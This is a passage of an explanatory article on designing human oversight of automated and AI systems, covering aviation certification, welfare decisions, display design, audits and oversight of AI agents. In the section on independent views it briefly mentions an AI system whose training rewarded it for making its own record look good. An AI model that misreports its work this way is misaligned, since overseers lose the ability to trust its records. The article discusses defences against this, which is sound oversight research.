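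Nobody could establish such a low failure rate for an AI model by testing alone. By the rule of three, it would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead rely on backups, cross-checks and evidence about how they built the equipment, and that evidence is harder to produce for a model that has learned from data.

A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out how the agency might approve such models. The paper's first two levels largely follow the four stages of automation.

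| EASA level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Helps people acquire or analyse information |
| 1B | Helps people choose what to do |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person, carrying out tasks under that person's direction |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person, deciding and acting under supervision |

EASA reserves the term "human-AI teaming" for level 2. Its proposed objectives for teaming include supporting the user's situation awareness and a shared understanding of the situation. For level 1A, it relies mostly on existing rules for cockpit display and control design. These rules could fail to cover software that creates a convincing but false picture, although EASA also considers how severe the effects of a failure would be.

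In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, which covers levels 1 and 2. The AI Act requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules, but Article 14 doesn't apply directly to AI in certified aircraft equipment.

### Green's objection to oversight duties

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that duties of this kind can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies call for. They defer to bad advice and override good advice. The policies still make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials can answer criticism by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm. That person then takes the blame when the algorithm fails.

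In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used software to select applications with a high risk of fraud or error, which officials then reviewed manually. The officials could clear an applicant, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they got no information about why the software had given an application a high risk score.

Whether promising human oversight helps applicants depends largely on what would happen without that promise. Suppose officials working alone wrongly refuse 30 applicants in 1,000, while a new system would wrongly refuse 50. An overseer who catches ten of the system's errors reduces its wrongful refusals to 40. But if the agency would not have won approval for the system without promising oversight, the promise has led to ten more wrongful refusals than if officials had continued to decide alone.

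Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before they adopt the algorithm. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

One reply is that much of the evidence comes from overseers who had too little time, training or information. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight suggest that better arrangements might succeed where those overseers failed. But an agency would still have to show that its own overseers have what they need, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

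Another reply is that overseers serve purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, identifies two. A named person can be accountable where software can't, and can bring empathy and knowledge of the context to a decision. An applicant may reasonably want to explain her illness to a person even if that person catches few software errors. But *Better together* finds that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice. An official also can't respond to circumstances that the summary has left out.

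Article 14's duties haven't begun, so there is no record of compliance to settle the argument. Related evidence mostly supports Green. In an experiment the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

Courts have sometimes examined whether promised human review was meaningful. Uber claimed that its employees reviewed cases before it deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. The drivers could challenge the deactivations because they knew they had lost their accounts. A benefits applicant may know that the agency refused her claim, but not that the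 official never saw the page of her medical report that supported it.

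## Design measures that keep the operator informed

The page that the benefits official never saw was probably in the agency's files. Linking to it from the summary would take little effort, but the official would also need a reason to click and time to read. Designers and managers have ways to provide the link, the reason and the time, though the evidence is much stronger for some methods than for others.

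### Source data one step away

The simplest measure is to link every label, symbol or sentence on the screen to the frame, reading or page behind it, and to show that source's origin and age. An officer could click on "warehouse" and look at the building. The links help operators catch wrong labels, lost qualifications and old data, and they add little clutter because each source stays hidden until someone opens it. They don't help operators see what the system has filtered out, because an item that never appears has no link.

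A display that combines readings of different ages should show the age of the oldest one. Some cockpit weather displays combine images from many ground radars and show how long ago the combined image was created. In 2012, the US National Transportation Safety Board warned that the radar readings in the image could be 15 to 20 minutes older than the display indicates. A storm moving at 40 knots travels 10 to 13 nautical miles in that time.

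Few studies have measured how often people open additional information. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), people chose unmanned vehicles for missions with advice from an imperfect aid. When participants could open a fuller display of the aid's calculations, they did so on 41% of missions, although it appeared without delay or added clutter. They opened it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Having the choice didn't make their decisions more accurate. In an earlier study that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, people selected the fuller information on 68% of trials.

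Those displays explained an aid's advice, which differs somewhat from having operators open the source data. The Pew Research Center measured something closer to that when it tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a source link inside Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Professionals may well do better, since a benefits official has more reason to check than someone looking up a recipe, but a link clearly doesn't ensure that anyone reads the source.

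### Enough time for each case

Many operators don't have time to open every source. If a person has *T* minutes for *N* cases, and needs *d* minutes to decide each one and another *s* minutes to read its source data, the largest share of cases they can check is (*T/N − d*)/*s*. With 420 working minutes, one minute per decision and five minutes per source, an operator can check every case if the daily quota is 70, but only 20% of them if it is 210.

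| Cases per day | Minutes per case | Largest share the person can check |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6 | 100% |
| 210 | 2 | 20% |
| 420 | 1 | 0% |

A manager who sets a quota of 420 cases leaves operators no time to check them, even if the manual calls for human oversight. Limiting the number of cases per person addresses this directly, but it requires more staff or a longer queue. The number of staff needed isn't always large. If officers spent half an hour on each of 100 targets a day, the work would take 50 hours, or about seven officers.

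Federal rules in the United States allow one person to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides a day, spread over at least eight hours. Some laboratories use imaging systems that select 22 small areas of each slide for the person to examine, and the person reviews the whole slide if something seems wrong. Regulators decided to count a slide as half if the person looks only at the selected areas, which would permit up to 200 a day. But Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues reported in 2010 that accuracy fell significantly when people using one of these systems examined more than 100. A limit based on how long the work takes may therefore be too high, because people's attention can decline before they reach it.

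### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence display shows operators which outputs most need their limited time. The best-known trial again involved ice on an aircraft's wing or tail. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid based on a neural network. All the pilots knew the aid's overall reliability, which was 70%, and half also saw its confidence, updated continually.

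Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, reports that pilots without the updated display made twice as many errors. She also points out that the trial can't show whether the display took attention away from other instruments, because every pilot in both groups missed an equipment failure that occurred once per session.

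Later results were less encouraging. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles with advice from an automated aid, and about half of them also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The confidence information had no overall effect on accuracy, speed or workload. When the aid was less confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, and took longer. Price also found no benefit in her own experiment, in which people used an aid to choose prescription drug plans.

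The results may differ because the confidence ratings were more informative in the icing trial. Advice there was correct 89% of the time when confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. If a pilot has only two possible responses, doing the opposite of low-confidence advice would be right 75% of the time. The students' aid was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% when somewhat confident. Automatically rejecting its advice would have been worse than following it at either level, so the rating could help only by prompting the students to look more closely.

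Before adding a confidence display, a designer should test whether low-confidence outputs are wrong much more often than high-confidence ones. An image model trained on few images of schools may label a school as a warehouse with high confidence, and the display would then discourage the operator from checking. Users may also misread the numbers. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, tested probabilistic weather displays with 18 private pilots and warns against assuming that pilots can quickly learn to use them.

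### Showing when sensors disagree

Disagreement between sensors can reveal a problem even when the software reports high confidence. In the earlier radar example, the fused aircraft symbol had the same calculated error whether the two radar readings agreed or were 0.6 km apart. Showing both readings beside the symbol would add some clutter, but it would let the operator see that there might be two aircraft.

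The Boeing 737 MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air disagreed. Because of a software mistake, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. When a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in 2018, its sensors differed by about 20 degrees and the crew got no alert. Indonesian investigators concluded that the alert could also have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor before that flight.

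After an alert, the operator must still decide which source is right. *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* surveyed 108 pilots, who most often reported conflicts over weather, typically between a certified instrument and an uncertified tablet app. Most acted on the certified source, partly because their training required it and partly because it showed the greater hazard. Both rules are sensible, but the survey can't show how often they led to the right choice. An officer who sees two image models disagree about whether a building is a school has no certified source to prefer, but could still act on the greater hazard and treat the building as a school until someone checks.

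### A second view that the system can't alter

Two sensors are much less useful if they fail together. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, during a test of its protection against stalling, killing all seven people on board. Water had frozen in two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, leaving them stuck at nearly the same value. The flight computers used the two readings that agreed and rejected the third sensor, which was working.

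If two detectors each miss 10% of school buses and their misses are independent, together they will miss only 1%. But if the second is an AI model trained on the same images as the first, it may miss nearly all the same buses, in which case the officer gains almost nothing from it. A second view should therefore be of a different kind, such as one from another type of sensor or from a person who works with the source data.

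It should also bypass the system the operator is checking. Airliners carry a standby horizon that works separately from the main displays, and a drone's camera could feed a plain screen as well as the targeting software. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a log the agent can't edit. This is the main defence against a system whose training has rewarded it for making its record look good, as with the vault camera.

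The evidence for these measures comes mostly from accidents and engineering practice rather than trials, and a second view isn't always worth adding. In the MASAI trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers even though only one radiologist, instead of two, read most of the mammograms.

### Displays that show the process itself

Ecological interface design shows operators the physical rules that the equipment must obey, rather than the software's conclusion, so that operators can see when one is broken. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed it in the late 1980s and early 1990s, after research on reliability at the Risø laboratory in Denmark. They wanted operators to be able to cope with events that designers hadn't foreseen, for which no alarm or procedure would exist.

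If 12 litres of water enter a tank each minute and eight leave, the tank should gain four litres a minute. A conventional screen shows the inflow, the outflow and the level as separate numbers, so an operator who sees the tank gaining only one litre a minute has to do the subtraction to notice that three are missing. An ecological display might draw the inflow and outflow as bars and join their ends with a line, whose slope shows how fast the level should change. If the level doesn't follow the slope, there is a leak or a faulty sensor. The operator can see the mismatch without knowing in advance which fault to look for.

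In 1996, Pawlak and Vicente tested an ecological display on a simulated heating and water system, with people who practised for an hour each weekday for four weeks. The display made no difference in normal operation, but when faults occurred, people using it tended to find them faster and diagnose them more accurately. Automation usually has almost the opposite effect, helping until something breaks.

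An ecological display requires a lengthy analysis of the plant and enough sensors to measure what its rules describe. Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson found in 2004 that minimal instrumentation may make it harder for people to diagnose failures with such a display. For instance, if software calculates a tank's outflow from its inflow and level, the three figures will always balance, even when the tank is leaking.

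Ecological displays also work better for subjects governed by physical laws or limits. Water and energy obey conservation laws. Aircraft can climb and turn only so fast, so a display could show that a track is physically impossible. But no such law distinguishes a school from a warehouse, so an ecological display would do little to help the officer who was given the wrong label.

### Displays that explain the system

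Transparency displays show what an automated system is doing and why. A common model divides this information into three levels: the system's goals and current plan, its reasoning, and its projections of what will happen, often with their uncertainty. These levels resemble the three levels of situation awareness, but they describe the system as well as the world.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the three levels of transparency with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. At each level, the software offered a preferred plan and an alternative for each of eight missions, and the preferred plan was wrong in three. Operators performed better as the display showed more information, without any increase in workload or response time.

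Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 such experiments and found promising but uneven results. Nine measured situation awareness, with some finding an improvement and others no effect. Most found no increase in workload. Twelve of the 17 used participants who weren't experts in the task. In a later trial of this kind, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. The related dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on awareness and performance but not on workload.

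A nuclear simulator study in the review shows that a display can take attention away from the plant. Licensed operators responded faster when information about the automation appeared beside the components it controlled. But they noticed fewer deviations in the plant and verified less information when separate screens showed the activities of an agent running the whole plant.

A bigger concern is that, in the experiment with 131 students, the fuller display helped people accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree overall. They could have found the mistakes from the information on screen. When the aid overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the map showed the rain but the aid's graph did not. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency greatly improved accuracy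 and made people depend more on automation. A clear explanation can evidently make advice more persuasive without prompting people to check it against the source data.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the amount of extra information people received and whether it came with a recommendation. People seemed to examine the information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the extra information improved their decisions only when they had one. Removing the recommendation from a targeting screen while keeping the analysis would therefore not necessarily improve decisions.

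### Auditing rejected items

The main way to find items that a filter wrongly rejected is to check a random sample of everything it rejected. When software sorts documents for a lawsuit, lawyers do this with an elusion test, which samples the documents that the software classed as irrelevant.

Auditors who read only rejected items are especially prone to the prevalence effect. An agency could avoid this by mixing the audit sample into the ordinary queue and hiding the filter's scores. In the earlier example, 443 items reached the operator and 45 of them mattered. Adding 300 rejected items would give a queue of 743, of which about 6% would still matter. Operators who can't tell which items were rejected have to read them all carefully. However, they would have 68% more items to read, and in some systems they would lose scores that help them prioritize.

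An audit also achieves little unless someone at the agency has the authority to act on the result, for example by lowering the threshold or withdrawing the system if the audit shows that the filter drops buses. The case for audits rests on statistical reasoning, not on a trial showing that agencies with audits make fewer harmful decisions.

### Planting test cases

Planted cases test the operator as well as the filter. Airport scanners can insert a fake gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real bag and then show the screener whether they caught it. This raises the share of bags that appear to contain a target and records how well each screener performs. It requires no extra staff, but each planted threat takes some time.

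A planted case measures different things depending on where the tester inserts it. A frame showing a school bus, inserted before the filter, tests whether the bus reaches the officer and whether the officer notices it, but inserted after the filter, it tests only whether the officer notices. Individual scores are also imprecise. A person who catches 35 of 50 planted cases could have a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 81%, and might need months of work to see that many.

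J. Elin Bahner and colleagues reported in 2008 that people checked an aid's diagnoses more thoroughly if they had experienced its failures in training. The experiment had only 24 participants, and some still checked too little, but the result suggests that experiencing errors makes people check more than a warning does. Many students in the life-support study ignored the warning they were given.

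The system needs to reliably flag planted cases before anyone acts on them. Otherwise, operators can mistake them for real events, as in the American false alarm of 1979, when exercise data appeared as a Soviet attack. A targeting system should never contain a planted target that could lead to a real strike.

### Judging first, and working without the aid

Operators can also record their own judgement before they see the system's. For a mammogram, for example, the software would withhold its marks until the radiologist had read the image. This addresses operators' tendency to stop searching once they reach a mark and to accept a plausible label.

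Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of slowing people down in a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, who used AI suggestions to change the ingredients of meals. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when the suggestions only came with explanations. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses features by user satisfaction would probably drop them.

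Asking professionals to record a provisional answer before they see the AI's may make them rely on the AI too little. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded an answer first were no slower, but they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. The measure seems to make people more independent, which helps only if their own judgement is good enough. It can't help if a filter has already removed the image they needed to see.

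Regular practice without the aid is meant to preserve operators' own judgement. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their aircraft-handling skills were rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display. Practice should therefore cover working out what is happening as well as operating the controls.

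Doctors may miss some patients' adenomas when they practise without the AI aid. In one of the colonoscopy trials, the aid raised the adenoma detection rate by about nine percentage points, so if doctors did one examination in ten without it, they would detect adenomas in about nine fewer patients per 1,000 examined. They could practise on recorded videos instead, but that wouldn't exercise the skill of steering the camera. The mixed results from Poland and Norway don't show how much unaided work doctors need, or whether they need any. Operators have a stronger reason to practise if their control room must be able to run without its software.

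### Measures proposed for AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues divide the work of supporting supervisors between developers and deployers. They want developers to add friction, such as a pause or a question, at important steps, and to build screens that help users regain their understanding of what an agent is doing. They reason that people who have been approving routine steps don't easily switch to careful thought.

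Fewer and better-placed requests could also reduce approval fatigue. If an agent takes 600 steps and asks for approval at only five, a supervisor with ten minutes can spend two minutes on each request. But someone must choose those five steps, and if the agent does, the requests become another filter on what the supervisor sees.

Simply displaying more of an agent's work is unlikely to help. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites earlier findings that showing more steps can make an agent's behaviour harder to understand. It draws three principles from that work: give an overview first with optional detail, keep each step traceable, and involve the user selectively. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that additional oversight aids improve understanding but add to workload.

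*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) describes activity records, a portal through which people can correct an agent, and a dashboard for organisations that run thousands of agents. Its example, an agent that handles group email, shows that software can collect such records, but not that people who read them catch more mistakes. A dashboard covering thousands of agents is also a summary, so its users need access to the individual records.

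Mitchell and colleagues propose that deployers train people to recognise fatigue, rotate them and preserve their skills. Airports offer a model for rotation. Under EU rules, people screening cabin baggage shouldn't normally view X-ray images for more than 20 minutes without a break of at least ten minutes from viewing them.

| Measure | Who would introduce it | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
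| Pauses or questions at important steps | Developer | Proposed; similar pauses worked with AI advice about meals |
| Screens that restore the user's understanding | Developer | Proposed; results for simpler systems are mixed |
| Activity records and a portal | Developer | Demonstrated |
| Automated check of dangerous commands | Developer | Tested by Anthropic; it stopped far more of them than people did |
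| Fatigue training and rotation | Deployer | Proposed |
| Regular practice without the agent | Deployer | Proposed; evidence from medicine and aviation is mixed |

Only one measure in this table has been tested directly on agents. It reduces what people have to review but doesn't improve their knowledge of the agent's work, though it may still prevent more harm than the others. A developer could test the pauses fairly easily by planting dangerous commands, as Anthropic did, and comparing how many users refuse them with and without a pause.

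### Matching measures to forms of mediation

No single measure covers all four forms of mediation, and a product that combines several forms needs several measures. The ratings below concern whether a measure improves what operators notice or decide, except where noted in the table.

| Form of mediation | Main failure | Measures that address it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The decisive item never appears | Random audits; known cases run through the filter; a second view that bypasses it | Strong for measuring misses if samples are large; weak for improving decisions |
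| Highlighting | The operator stops looking or trusts a missing mark | Judging before the marks appear; planted unmarked targets; limits on cases; regular unaided work | Moderate for judging first, though mostly from other tasks, and it can reduce agreement with correct advice; weak to moderate for the rest |
| Fusion or reconstruction | An estimate looks like an observation | Source readings with their age; confidence; sensor disagreement; an independent sensor; ecological displays | Moderate for ecological displays in process control; mixed for confidence; mainly accidents and engineering practice for independent sensors; weak for AI-reconstructed images |
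| Summary | Missing facts, lost qualifications or invented details | Links to sources and to important entries left out; logs the system can't alter; time to read them | Moderate for finding omissions; weak for improving decisions |
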